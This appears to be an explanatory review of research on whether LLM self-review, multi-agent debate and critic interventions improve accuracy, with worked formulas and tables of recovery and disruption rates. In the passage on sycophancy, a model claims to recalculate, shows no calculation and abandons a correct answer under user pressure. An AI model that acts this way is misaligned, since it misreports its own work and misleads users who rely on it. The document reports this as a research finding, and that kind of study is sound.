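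Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, separate the two decisions and sort an agent's responses into four outcomes.

| Outcome | Name in the paper | In the bus briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Sound work kept | Boundary | 420 stays 420 |
| Wrong work kept | Inherit-propagate | 1,240 stays 1,240 |
| Wrong work corrected | Detect-correct | 1,240 becomes 420 |
| Wrong work replaced by another wrong answer | Detect-miscorrect | 1,240 becomes 820 |

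An agent can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, for example by changing 420 to 1,240. Nilayam and colleagues write that these cases make up less than 2 percent of revisions, and therefore count them under the fourth outcome. But their accuracy figures imply a much larger share.

### How often revisions ended wrong

The study covers five models, from a Llama model with one billion parameters to gpt-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions come from GSM8K, the harder part of the MATH-500 maths test, GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and AIME (60 competition maths problems). The study did not run every model on every test. In each debate, three copies of a model answered over five rounds, counting the first answers. In self-correction, a single agent reviewed its own answer once.

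A program compared each answer with the same agent's previous one and recorded any change as a detection, regardless of why the answer changed.

In all 14 combinations of model, test and method with enough revisions to analyse, most revisions (53 to 94 percent) ended in a wrong answer. The rate of revision varied far more. In debates, agents changed between 1.3 and 21 percent of their answers from one round to the next. On the same tests, gpt-4.1 changed its answers roughly four to eight times as often as Gemini, both in debate and alone. The table shows the debates.

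| Model and test | Answers changed per round | Changes that ended wrong | Accuracy, first to last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, GSM8K | 11.9% | 93.7% | 42.0% to 33.0% |
| gpt-4.1, AIME | 21.0% | 84.2% | 36.7% to 45.2% |
| gpt-4.1-nano, hard MATH | 13.4% | 80.3% | 67.4% to 66.2% |
| gpt-4.1, hard MATH | 9.2% | 78.7% | 75.9% to 74.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, hard MATH | 3.1% | 73.1% | 80.2% to 80.6% |
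| gpt-4.1, GPQA | 8.4% | 66.9% | 66.4% to 66.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, hard MATH | 1.3% | 64.4% | 79.4% to 81.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPQA | 1.7% | 53.5% | 68.6% to 74.1% |

Nilayam and colleagues argue that because most revisions end in a wrong answer, adding agents, rounds or reviews can't improve expected accuracy unless the share of revisions that end wrong falls. Their AIME result contradicts this. About 84 percent of gpt-4.1's revisions on AIME ended in a wrong answer, the second-highest share among the debates, yet accuracy rose by 8.5 points, more than in any other group.

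### Counting the right answers lost

The argument fails because replacing one wrong answer with another costs no accuracy. Only two kinds of change affect the score:

change in accuracy = share of answers going from wrong to right − share going from right to wrong

The share of revisions that ended wrong includes both harmless and harmful changes. For gpt-4.1, the accuracy figures allow an estimate of the number of each.

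When gpt-4.1 reviewed its own GPQA answers, it changed 21.65 percent of them, and about 34 percent of the changes were to correct answers. Those corrections alone would have raised accuracy by about 7 points, but it fell by 2, from 66.5 to 64.5 percent, so the model must have changed about 9 percent of all answers from right to wrong. The second column of the table gives this calculation in numbers of answers, and the third applies it to the AIME debates.

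| Changes by gpt-4.1 | Self-correction on GPQA | Debate on AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 126 | 431 |
| Wrong to right | 43 | 68 |
| Right to wrong | about 55 | about 22 |
| Wrong to another wrong answer | about 28 | about 341 |
| Net change in right answers | −12 | +46 |
| Share of changes that ended wrong | 66% | 84% |

A smaller share of revisions ended in a wrong answer on GPQA than on AIME, but self-correction did more harm on GPQA because most of the revisions that ended wrong had replaced a correct answer. On AIME, most of the revised answers were already wrong, so revising them could do little harm.

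The estimated 55 spoiled answers are about 44 percent of the revisions on GPQA, but the paper's figure is under 2 percent. Unreadable answers can't explain the gap. The program could not compare 12 pairs of answers, and even if all 12 were right answers that became unreadable, at least 43 revisions (34 percent) would still have gone from right to wrong. The Llama debates appear to have a similar problem, with about a quarter of revisions spoiling a right answer. Nothing in the paper's method or appendices reconciles these figures.

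The finding that most revisions end in a wrong answer still holds after this correction, because it depends only on the final answers. The paper's explanation, that models notice errors and then fail to fix them, fits AIME much better than GPQA. On GPQA, the larger problem was that gpt-4.1 changed answers it should have kept.

How much revision helps also depends on how many answers were right at the start. In Zhang's version of the accounting, A is the initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and d the share of right answers that it spoils:

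change in accuracy = (1 − A) · c − A · d

Suppose a model reviews its answers, correcting 30 percent of the wrong ones and spoiling 2 percent of the right ones. If half its answers were right at first, its accuracy rises by 14 points. If 95 percent were right, its accuracy falls by 0.4 points, because it has 19 right answers to spoil for every wrong one it could correct. At the same correction rate, a model that starts out more accurate must therefore spoil a much smaller share of its right answers for the review to help.

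Zhang's counts include both situations. Llama 3.1 8B initially got 17 percent of its GSM8K answers right. It then corrected 381 answers and changed 44 from right to wrong. Accuracy rose by 25.5 points, even though the model lost nearly a fifth of its initially right answers. On BoolQ, where every answer is yes or no, Llama 3.1 70B corrected 122 answers and changed 159 from right to wrong. Each question has only one wrong answer, so any revision that ends wrong must have replaced a right answer. About 57 percent of that model's revisions ended wrong, well below gpt-4.1's 84 percent on AIME, but together the model's revisions lowered accuracy by 1.1 points.

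The wording of a review prompt can affect how many answers a model corrects and how many it spoils. Zhang gave 11 models five review prompts for the same BoolQ answers, and average accuracy fell with all five, though least with a neutral prompt. Prompts that pushed harder for a change led to more corrections, but the number of spoiled answers rose by even more.

### Why debate sometimes helps

The AIME gain seems to have come from agents switching to right answers, perhaps because an agent that saw two others agree tended to join them. Nilayam and colleagues suggest instead that it came from majority voting, which gives the right answer if two of three agents reach it independently. They point out that 6.7 of the 8.5 points came in the first exchange of answers. But the accuracies they report appear to be averages over individual agents, which counting votes can't raise. The final 45.19 percent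 corresponds to 244 of 540 individual answers, and to no whole number of the 180 possible votes.

Agents could also vote on their first answers without debating. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models debate mathematically, with agents that update their beliefs according to the answers they see. In this model, an agent's expected belief in the right answer stays the same from round to round, which makes it a martingale. Individual agents move towards or away from the truth, but these movements cancel on average, and voting accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

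Real agents sometimes do better than this model predicts. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), a small Qwen2.5 model gained little from debate over a simple vote, as the theory predicts, while a Qwen3 model of similar size gained in every round. Debate can improve on a vote if agents recognize right answers better than they produce them. The AIME gain would fit this explanation, which Nilayam and colleagues did not test.

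In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) had three copies of a model answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and debate for three rounds. In 6,525 debates among small open models, debate turned 804 wrong majorities into right ones and 251 right majorities into wrong ones, raising accuracy by about 8.5 percentage points over the first vote.

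How often agents changed their answers was a poor guide to how many correct majorities they lost. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B revised their answers at almost the same rate in these debates, but Llama lost 8.5 percent of its correct majorities and Sonnet only 2.2 percent. A small change in accuracy can also result from larger changes in opposite directions. Debate among copies of GLM-4.6 lowered accuracy from 76.0 to 75.5 percent on 200 questions because the agents lost six correct majorities and corrected five wrong ones.

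Debate also tends to make agents agree, whether or not they are right. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), copies of a Qwen model agreed unanimously on 99.3 percent of questions when they debated and on 83.6 percent when each reconsidered alone. They were unanimously wrong on 13.7 percent with debate and 8.8 percent without it. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) attributes changes from right to wrong answers partly to social effects like this one, and argues that the way to limit the harm from debate is to reduce these changes.

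### Gains from answers that became readable

Gemini's accuracy on GPQA rose by 5.4 points, or about 97 answers, but only 54 of its revisions ended in a correct answer, so changed answers can't account for the other 43. The scoring program probably couldn't read many of Gemini's first answers and counted them as wrong until the model stated an answer properly in a later round.

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, show how large this effect can be. They asked models to review their answers, then separated the change in accuracy from cases where the program could read the answers both before and after review from the change due to answers becoming readable or unreadable. On MMLU, another knowledge test, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model appeared to gain 14.5 points from review, but only 0.8 of those points came from cases where both answers were readable.

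To test the explanation, Chen and colleagues kept the models' existing reasoning and forced them to end it with an answer in a valid format. The gain on MMLU shrank from 14.5 to 5.3 points. Across the eight model-test combinations with the most unreadable answers, this removed a median of 71 percent of the gap between the apparent effect of review and its effect on readable answers. Some of the rest may be real improvement, or the forced ending may have helped the model to answer.

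The same problem can make review look harmful. On GSM8K, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model seemed to lose 6.8 points when the prompts encouraged long reviews, which often ran out of space before the final answer. With shorter reviews and more space, it gained 1.0 point. If a study reports only accuracy before and after review, the change may therefore reflect how often the model finishes its answers.

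Ties can have a similar effect in debates. In one of Li and colleagues' maths experiments, three agents using a small reasoning model lost 72 correct majorities during debate and corrected only 22 wrong ones. Accuracy nevertheless rose from 78.3 to 81.4 percent, because debate settled many questions on which the agents had at first failed to form a majority. Across 12 experiments, accuracy was 1.4 to 4.8 points lower when each agent reviewed only its own answer than when the agents debated. Most of this difference disappeared when the researchers gave tied votes the credit that a random choice among the tied answers would earn.

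### When a change shows that the model noticed something

Even a readable, changed answer does not prove that the model found an error. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to say whether the result of a long calculation was smaller or larger than 93.5. The true result was 87. Haiku calculated 93 and so still correctly answered "smaller". When the user said they were fairly confident that the answer was wrong, Haiku announced that it would recalculate, showed no calculation, gave a new wrong value and switched to "larger". Under the rule that Nilayam and colleagues use, this counts as a detection. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Claude changed 98.7 percent of its answers on one task, which is little evidence of whether it could tell which of them were wrong.

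In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) compared how often five older models changed wrong and right answers when reviewing their work on four-option maths questions. The models changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they could detect their errors to some extent. But reviewing barely changed their accuracy.

Tao and colleagues then told the models whether each answer was right, so the models no longer had to notice errors themselves. A model that rules out its first choice and guesses among the other three options would correct a third of its wrong answers.

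| Model | Wrong answers corrected after being told |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o | 33.4% |
| Mistral Large | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16.8% |

Only the two strongest models in the table did better than guessing. Mistral and Llama did much worse, which means they often kept the rejected answer or chose another wrong one. This is the best evidence for the second half of Nilayam and colleagues' argument, because here the models had been told their answers were wrong. The message still raised overall accuracy for all five models, partly because they kept at least 97 percent of the answers they were told were right.

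The researchers also compared reviewing an answer with answering the question again. On the maths questions, four of the five models did about equally well either way, and Claude did slightly worse when it reviewed. On a task about the order of events, Claude did slightly better when it reviewed, and the other four again showed no clear difference.

Li suggests that correcting errors gets harder as models improve, because strong models' remaining errors are "deeper", such as misreading the problem, while weak models make more slips. This could explain why a stronger model sometimes corrects a smaller share of its errors. In Tao and colleagues' test, however, the most accurate model corrected the largest share.

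### Results on newer models

Nilayam and colleagues tested models well behind those of late 2026, and ran Gemini with its reasoning mode off. Newer models seem to change fewer right answers to wrong ones in debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared models' judgments before and after a debate, on nearly 200 cases for each model.

| Model | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net change, in points |
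|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.6% | 1.0% | +5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.0% | 0.0% | +3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.1% | 5.6% | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 5.6% | −1.5 |

The two older models corrected nearly as many judgments as GPT-5.2, or more than Gemini 3 Flash, but lost the benefit by making correct ones wrong. Only GPT-5.2's gain was statistically clear. Li and colleagues similarly found just one lost majority in 200 debates each for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

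When models reason before their first answer, debate spoils fewer right majorities and corrects fewer wrong ones. Li and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b from low to medium, and its first votes became more accurate. The number of right majorities spoiled by debate fell from 43 to 33, and the number of wrong ones corrected fell from 78 to 49. Both kinds of change still occurred in all 11 of their experiments with reasoning models.

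Review without debate has helped less. Tao and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's score fell from 84.2 to 83.1 percent after it reviewed its own answers, and GPT-5-mini's fell from 96.8 to 96.4 percent. Chen and colleagues tested two models much larger than their Qwen models, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Review appeared to add up to 27.5 points, but the net effect was exactly zero in all five tests on questions where the answers before and after review were both readable. Many first answers in those tests were unreadable, so this result is less certain than the results for the smaller models.

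None of these experiments includes the best current models. The closest evidence comes from Cuadron and Gupta's coding experiment, in which more recent agents left more than half of their mistakes in place after being told that their code had failed. Much newer models therefore still have trouble finding a correct replacement, at least when they learn only that something is wrong.

### Giving the agent something to correct with

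The results change when the agent receives the missing fact. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) describes a system that checks a model's claims about chemicals and materials against reference values. When it flags a claim, it gives the model the reference value and asks for a new answer. The paper calculates the error rate after correction as

e₁ = e₀ · (1 − r · p) + (1 − e₀) · f · b

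Here e₀ is the error rate before correction, r is the share of wrong claims that the system flags, and p is the share of those that the model then corrects. In the second term, which covers the harm, f is the share of correct claims that the system flags, and b is the share of those that the model then makes wrong.

In an invented example, 30 percent of claims are wrong, and the system flags 60 percent of the wrong claims and 10 percent of the correct ones. The model then rewrites the flagged claims, which makes 5 percent of the correct ones wrong. If it repairs 90 percent of the flagged errors, the error rate falls from 30 to about 14 percent. If it repairs only 5 percent, the rate stays above 29 percent, even though the system flags the same errors in both cases.

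With reference values, the model repaired 80 to 97 percent of flagged errors, while the share of errors flagged ranged from 19 to 94 percent. Noticing errors was therefore the main limit, the reverse of what Nilayam and colleagues describe. Without reference values, the model repaired almost none of the flagged errors about rare facts it had never learned, so flagging more errors did not improve accuracy.

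The reviewer that wrote 820 had the right table but still had to work out which number answered the question. A check that supplied the value from the deliveries column, along with its heading, would have given the reviewer much less opportunity to replace one error with another.

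## Why an accurate alarm can still lower the success rate

An intervention can turn a failing run into a success, but it can also interrupt an agent that was about to succeed. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects using a critic, a model that reads a run in progress and predicts whether it will fail. The critic scored very well on recorded runs, yet acting on its warnings lowered one agent's success rate by about 26 percentage points.

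### Recoveries and disruptions

To measure an intervention, researchers run the same tasks with and without it. Each task then has one of four outcomes.

| | Fails with the intervention | Succeeds with the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails without it** | Unchanged failure | Recovery |
| **Succeeds without it** | Disruption | Unchanged success |

Let p be the failure rate without the intervention. The recovery rate, r, is the share of failing runs that the intervention turns into successes. The disruption rate, d, is the share of successful runs that it turns into failures. Recoveries make up p · r of all runs and disruptions (1 − p) · d, so

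change in success rate = p · r − (1 − p) · d

Zhang's formula for revised answers has the same form, with answers in place of runs. The change is positive when p · r is greater than (1 − p) · d. Adding p · d to both sides and dividing by r + d gives the condition

p > d / (r + d)

If an intervention recovers failing runs and disrupts successful ones at equal rates, it helps only an agent that fails more than half the time. The higher the disruption rate, the more often the agent has to fail for the intervention to help.

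Vasudev and colleagues estimated these rates in a pilot with 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent finds and moves objects by typing commands. An agent running on the model Qwen-3-8B failed 89 percent of the time. Rolling back its latest action whenever the critic predicted failure recovered about 12 percent of the failing runs and disrupted about 56 percent of the successful ones. The threshold is therefore 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or about 0.82. The failure rate of 0.89 was above this threshold, and the formula gives a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points. The intervention helped despite disrupting more than half of the successful runs because only 11 percent of runs succeeded without it.

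The same agent failed on 43 percent of HotpotQA questions. If r and d stayed the same, the success rate would fall by about 27 percentage points (0.43 × 0.12 − 0.57 × 0.56 = −0.27).

The actual loss on those questions was much smaller, between 2 and 7 points, so r and d must have changed. They also changed between the pilot and the full test on 202 household tasks, where the agent failed 94 percent of the time. The pilot's rates correctly predicted that intervention would help there, but they predicted a gain of 8 points, and the best version of the intervention gained 2.8.

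A pilot on hard tasks contains few successes to disrupt, so its estimate of the disruption rate is imprecise. The published percentages match a pilot of 150 runs in which 16 succeeded without the critic, and 9 of those 16 failed with it. With only 16 successes, the true disruption rate could be anywhere from roughly 0.3 to 0.8.

Both rates depend on the detector and on the response to its flags. If the detector flags each run at most once, r is the share of failing runs it flags multiplied by the share of those that the response repairs, and d is the share of sound runs it flags multiplied by the share of those that the response breaks. In the earlier example of 100 runs, r is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and d is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the threshold is 0.09, below the failure rate of 0.30. If the response repaired only 5 percent of the flagged failures, the threshold would rise to 0.44, above the failure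 rate, and the same detector would lower the success rate.

### An experiment with three agents

Vasudev and colleagues trained their critic, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, on 7,636 steps from runs on HotpotQA and GAIA. They labelled each step with the final outcome of its run. The critic's AUROC was 0.94 on steps from 21 held-out tasks.

The system intervened when the critic's estimate of the chance of failure exceeded 60 percent. It either rolled back the agent's latest action and let the agent try again, or kept the action and added a warning that it might lead to failure. It could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions. The researchers tested both responses with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence, and the table gives the range of results across these four versions.

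| Benchmark and agent | Success without the critic | Success with the critic | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% | −7.3 to −2.3 |
| HotpotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% | −3.6 to 0.0 |
| HotpotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% | −29.3 to −25.5 |
| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% | −10.0 to −4.4 |
| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% | −11.1 to −3.3 |
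| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% | −34.5 to −30.0 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% | +1.1 to +2.8 |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% | −1.3 to +1.1 |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% | −0.8 to +0.5 |

No version raised any agent's success rate on HotpotQA or GAIA. On ALFWorld, the hardest of the three benchmarks, only the Qwen agent improved with every version. Its largest gain, 2.8 points, was statistically significant but smaller than the 4 points the experiment could reliably detect.

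On HotpotQA, all the disruptions happened in runs where the agent would have answered correctly within its first two steps. One question asked for a Cantonese slang term meaning "ghost man" that also refers to Westerners. Without the critic, the Qwen agent immediately and correctly answered "gweilo". With the critic, it reconsidered its answer after three interventions and finally gave Chinese characters instead of the English term.

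The same push to reconsider also led the agent to correct wrong answers. When asked which show a certain host was best known for, the agent first guessed *Saturday Night Live*. After three interventions, it searched further and found the right answer, *The Late Late Show*. More research helped because the first guess was wrong, but when an answer is already right, more research can't improve it and may lead the agent to change it.

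The critic made some agents more likely to give no answer. The share of HotpotQA questions that MiniMax left unanswered rose from 3.3 percent without the critic to 46.1 percent with it, because repeated interventions used up its allowed steps. Correcting the critic's overconfidence reduced interventions by 71 percent for GLM but by only 3 percent for MiniMax, so the correction gave MiniMax little protection from false alarms.

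A more detailed warning did not reliably help. When the agent's own model wrote an explanation of what might be wrong, Qwen's success rate on HotpotQA rose from 49.7 percent with the standard warning to 54.0 percent, still below the 57.0 percent it reached without the critic. MiniMax's success rate fell from 36.7 to 24.7 percent.

Vasudev and colleagues tested whether the critic's timing mattered by comparing it with simple rules for when to roll back the Qwen agent on HotpotQA.

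| When the system rolled back an action | Success |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0% |
| At a random 20% of steps | 48.3% |
| At a random 50% of steps | 41.7% |
| At random, as often as the critic | 49.0% |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |
| When the critic put the risk above 60% | 51.0% |
| When the critic put the risk above 70% | 54.0% |

At its usual threshold, the critic did only 2 points better than random interventions at the same rate, a difference that could easily be chance. But the same setting scored 54.7 percent in the main experiment, so its timing may have helped somewhat more. In both cases, every rule that triggered interventions did worse than leaving the agent alone.

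Vasudev and colleagues recommend not intervening in the first two steps. That makes sense for questions an agent can answer immediately, but waiting can remove the benefit of intervening. On the household tasks, the Qwen agent succeeded in 5.8 percent of runs with no intervention, up to 7.9 percent when rollbacks were possible from the start, and 4.3 percent when rollbacks were possible only late in the run.

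The paper attributes the differences between agents to their recovery and disruption rates, but its published rates don't fit its results. It gives MiniMax a disruption rate of 0.35 on HotpotQA and GAIA combined. But MiniMax's fall from 64.0 to 38.5 percent on HotpotQA means that at least 40 percent of its successful runs failed, and its fall on GAIA means that at least 64 percent did, both above the published rate. The counts for GLM imply a gain of about 14 points, but GLM gained on neither benchmark. The formula still holds for any set of paired runs, and the measured losses don't depend on these counts, but the counts can't explain why MiniMax lost so much more than GLM.

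The experiment has other limits. It tested single agents in one software framework, so it doesn't show what happens when an intervention changes a message that other agents are waiting for. Neither response told the agent what was wrong, and responses that did might disrupt it less. The critic was small, though a 14-billion-parameter version trained on the same data predicted failure no better. The experiment used only 100, 30 and 202 tasks from its three benchmarks, and the agents' models are well behind those of late 2026. The researchers work at Writer, a company that sells AI systems to businesses.

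### Choosing between finished runs

A perfect critic would intervene only in runs that were going to fail, so the disruption rate would be zero and the gain would be p · r. Vasudev and colleagues estimated this ceiling for rollbacks on HotpotQA by counting only the interventions in runs that failed without the critic. They compared this estimate with running each task twice and always delivering the better result.

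| Agent | Gain from rollback with perfect prediction | Gain from perfect choice between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 7.7 points | 11.0 points |
| GLM-4.7 | 4.7 points | 6.7 points |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 4.0 points | 11.0 points |

Even perfect prediction would add only about 4 to 8 points, because rollback rescued fewer than one in five of the failing runs. Raising that limit takes a better response to predicted failures rather than a better critic. Choosing between finished runs could add about 7 to 11 points, with no risk of derailing an agent. Vasudev and colleagues recommend this approach whenever an intervention disrupts runs at a higher rate than it recovers them.

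Reaching either ceiling would require a perfect judge, and a second run helps much less with a real one. In a small trial, the researchers used the critic's scores to choose between two runs, exactly one of which had succeeded. The choice was correct in 7 of 11 cases for GLM but only 2 of 8 for Qwen, which is worse than guessing, although the samples are too small to support much of a conclusion. Results were better in larger tests. *TRACE* (2026) trained a model to choose among 16 finished runs of search agents and reached an average accuracy of 78.6 percent, 3.1 points above a majority vote over the same runs. Scout, the judge trained by Rahman and colleagues, added more than 8 points on computer tasks.

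A second run at least doubles the computation, and it's only practical if the runs have no lasting effects. A company can generate two versions of the bus briefing and discard one, but an agent that orders supplies would have to stop both runs before paying.

The gain from a second run also shows how much results vary by chance. The second run added 11 points to Qwen's success rate, so in about 11 percent of tasks the first run failed and the second succeeded. The reverse should happen about equally often. Comparing two ordinary runs, with no critic involved, would therefore show apparent recovery and disruption rates of about 26 percent (11 of 43 failures) and 19 percent (11 of 57 successes). In one set of 100 HotpotQA runs with the critic, Vasudev and colleagues counted 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions. Many of these could be due to chance, unless using the same random seed kept the paired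 runs identical up to the first intervention.

Such chance changes cancel out in the average success rate, so they don't explain MiniMax's large fall. But they make it risky to apply rates from one benchmark to another. An intervention that did nothing would appear to have a threshold equal to the agent's current failure rate, so the formula would wrongly predict a gain on any harder benchmark.

### How a high detection score can mislead

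AUROC measures a critic's performance across all possible thresholds, but a working system uses just one. In 100 HotpotQA runs, the Qwen agent would have answered 58 questions correctly on its own. The critic triggered at least three interventions in 78 runs. Even if those included all 42 runs that would have failed, at least 36 of the 58 runs that would have succeeded, or 62 percent, had false alarms. A critic with an AUROC of 0.94 can raise this many false alarms if its threshold is too low, or if its scores on single steps poorly predict how often it will flag a whole run.

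A monitor with a lower AUROC can still detect errors better at the threshold in use. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes a change to a monitor's training that lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. At a threshold meant to allow a 10 percent false-alarm rate, the change raised the share of bad cases caught from 77.8 to 81.1 percent and reduced false alarms. A similar change aimed at a 5 percent rate reduced the share caught from 71.9 to 57.4 percent.

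The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common failures are, which AUROC doesn't reflect. Naagarajan and Streif point out that 144 of the 165 runs in one of their tests were failures, which made 97 to 99 percent of flags correct. Suppose a detector catches 60 percent of failures and raises false alarms on 10 percent of sound runs. If 87 percent of runs fail, about 98 percent of its flags are correct. If 5 percent fail, only 24 percent of its flags are correct, and most interventions will interrupt sound work.

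A critic may also score highly by recognizing hard tasks, without detecting anything wrong in a particular run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh et al., 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved the easy task nine times and the hard one once. A predictor that uses only each task's failure rate assigns a risk of 0.1 to every attempt at the easy task and 0.9 to every attempt at the hard one.

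The ten failed and ten successful runs form 100 pairs. In 81 pairs, the failed run comes from the hard task and the successful one from the easy task, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In 18 pairs, both runs come from the same task, so they tie and each pair counts as half. The predictor ranks the remaining pair incorrectly. Its AUROC is therefore (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, although it can't distinguish successful runs from failed runs of the same task.

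In the collections of repeated runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, more than 99.9 percent of such pairs involved different tasks or different agents. On 80,036 coding runs, a predictor based only on how often each agent failed at each task reached an AUROC of 0.945. A predictor based on the first five turns of each run reached 0.69 on the same runs, but only 0.54 when comparing attempts by the same agent at the same task.

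Published monitors did no better early in a run. One, EarlyEval, reached 0.72 across tasks before the agent had done anything. Dubey's monitor scored between 0.44 and 0.55 across tasks during the first thirty steps on another collection of coding runs. Detection improved later in the runs and was better for weaker agents. Among 17 models on a mixed set of tasks, the score within tasks was 0.832 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest, so this kind of prediction may get harder as agents improve.

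The researchers also replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget to find out when stopping flagged runs early would help. On one collection, a monitor needed a within-task score of 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget, to increase the number of tasks solved. The early monitors they tested reached 0.50 to 0.55. Knowing which tasks were hard was far more useful for deciding how to allocate tokens. With two million tokens, a method that favoured tasks likely to succeed with few tokens solved 162 tasks, compared with 53 when the system took the tasks in turn. The replays only tested stopping runs, so the required scores may differ for other interventions, such as repair.

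Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues include the critic from *The Intervention Paradox* among predictors tested on many tasks at once. Its labels came from the outcomes of whole runs, and Vasudev and colleagues published no score within individual tasks, so some of its 0.94 score may come from telling hard tasks from easy ones. If the critic had learned that questions about bus fleets often go wrong, it would flag the researcher agent's note whether the agent wrote 1,240 or 420. Rolling back the correct note would then put a sound briefing at risk.

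Better detection sometimes goes with better results. *ACRO* (2026), which uses a critic to interrupt a simulated robot, compared several critics on three tasks. The robot succeeded in 71.3 percent of trials with a critic whose AUROC was 0.897 and in 77.6 percent with one whose AUROC was 0.939. It did better with every critic than with none, so the interruptions were already helping, and better detection could add to that benefit.

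### Errors that agents resolve themselves

Even a correct alarm may need no response, because agents resolve many errors themselves as they continue the task. *When to Intervene?* examined 1,259 recorded runs in which agents used websites and desktop programs. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every annotation. The agents resolved 725 of the 1,403 errors without outside help.

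| Agent's model and tasks | Errors | Resolved by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer tasks | 588 | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, computer tasks | 343 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5, computer tasks | 271 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5, web tasks | 201 | 32.8% |

In one run, an agent looking for a flight typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar. It noticed the mistake at the next step and reopened the airline's website three steps later. In 172 cases, an agent resolved its error without any sign that it had noticed.

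Agents never resolved nearly half of all errors in the recorded run. When they did resolve an error, it took a median of two steps on computer tasks and three on web tasks, though some errors took up to 78. If a monitor waited two steps before acting on a flag, roughly a quarter of the errors on computer tasks would therefore already be resolved.

Leaving an error alone can make a task fail. Agents completed 60.0 percent of the tasks in which they resolved every error, but only 18.0 percent of those in which they resolved some and 20.6 percent of those in which they resolved none. Some of this difference may be because the first group of tasks was easier, but the results suggest that a single remaining error is often enough to cause failure. Waiting to correct an error is also riskier when several agents work together. If the researcher agent corrects its note two steps after the writer has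 copied it, the draft still contains the old figure of 1,240.

A system could avoid this dilemma if it could predict which errors the agent would resolve. The researchers trained a predictor, ReCoF, that takes as input up to five steps ending with the error. Across the three models used for computer tasks, it identified 59 to 75 percent of the errors that the agents failed to resolve. When it predicted that an error would persist, it was correct about 70 to 72 percent of the time. The researchers supplied the location of each error, which a live monitor would have to detect. They also didn't intervene on any errors, so the study doesn't show whether acting on these predictions would raise the success rate.

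### Predicting whether a response will help

The available intervention may also fail to fix an error that the agent can't resolve. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested one intervention by copying a run at a chosen point and continuing it both with and without the intervention. They used household tasks from ALFWorld and made the agent's model always choose its most likely output, which removed most of the chance variation between runs.

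In some runs, the researchers replaced what the agent saw with an outdated observation. They then tested the effect of a refresh, which retrieved the current state of the simulated household. Among 106 tasks, refreshing after an outdated observation turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. When the original observation had been correct, refreshing turned 2 failures into successes and 6 successes into failures. Even accurate information can therefore cause an agent to fail a task it would otherwise have completed.

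Xiao and colleagues then trained a policy to estimate whether the agent had seen a faulty observation and how likely it was to succeed with and without a refresh. Across 300 runs on new tasks, the policy raised the success rate from 70.3 to 73.3 percent, rescuing 11 runs and spoiling 2. An anomaly detector that intervened about as often reached 72.3 percent, rescuing 6 and spoiling none. Predicting the effect of a refresh may therefore work better than acting on anomalies alone, but the one-point difference could be due to chance.

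Specific guidance can also shift the balance towards recoveries. In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) present a system that diagnoses what has gone wrong, such as a repeated search, and gives the agent advice based on earlier repairs of similar problems. They copied 200 runs at the point of intervention and continued each with and without the advice. The agent got past the immediate problem 60.5 percent of the time with advice and 33.5 percent without it. Its final score was higher with advice in 74 of the 200 comparisons, the same in 101 and lower in 25.

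Sentry's benefit depended heavily on checking whether an intervention was needed. On a simulated shopping site, the agent's average reward was 0.170 without help and 0.468 with the full system. When the researchers removed the check, the reward fell to 0.136, lower than with no help. They also describe how a fixed warning from another system, AgentGuard, helped an agent out of a search loop but later misfired. The page looked the same after the agent chose a product option, which triggered the warning for lack of progress, and the agent left the page and lost its choices.

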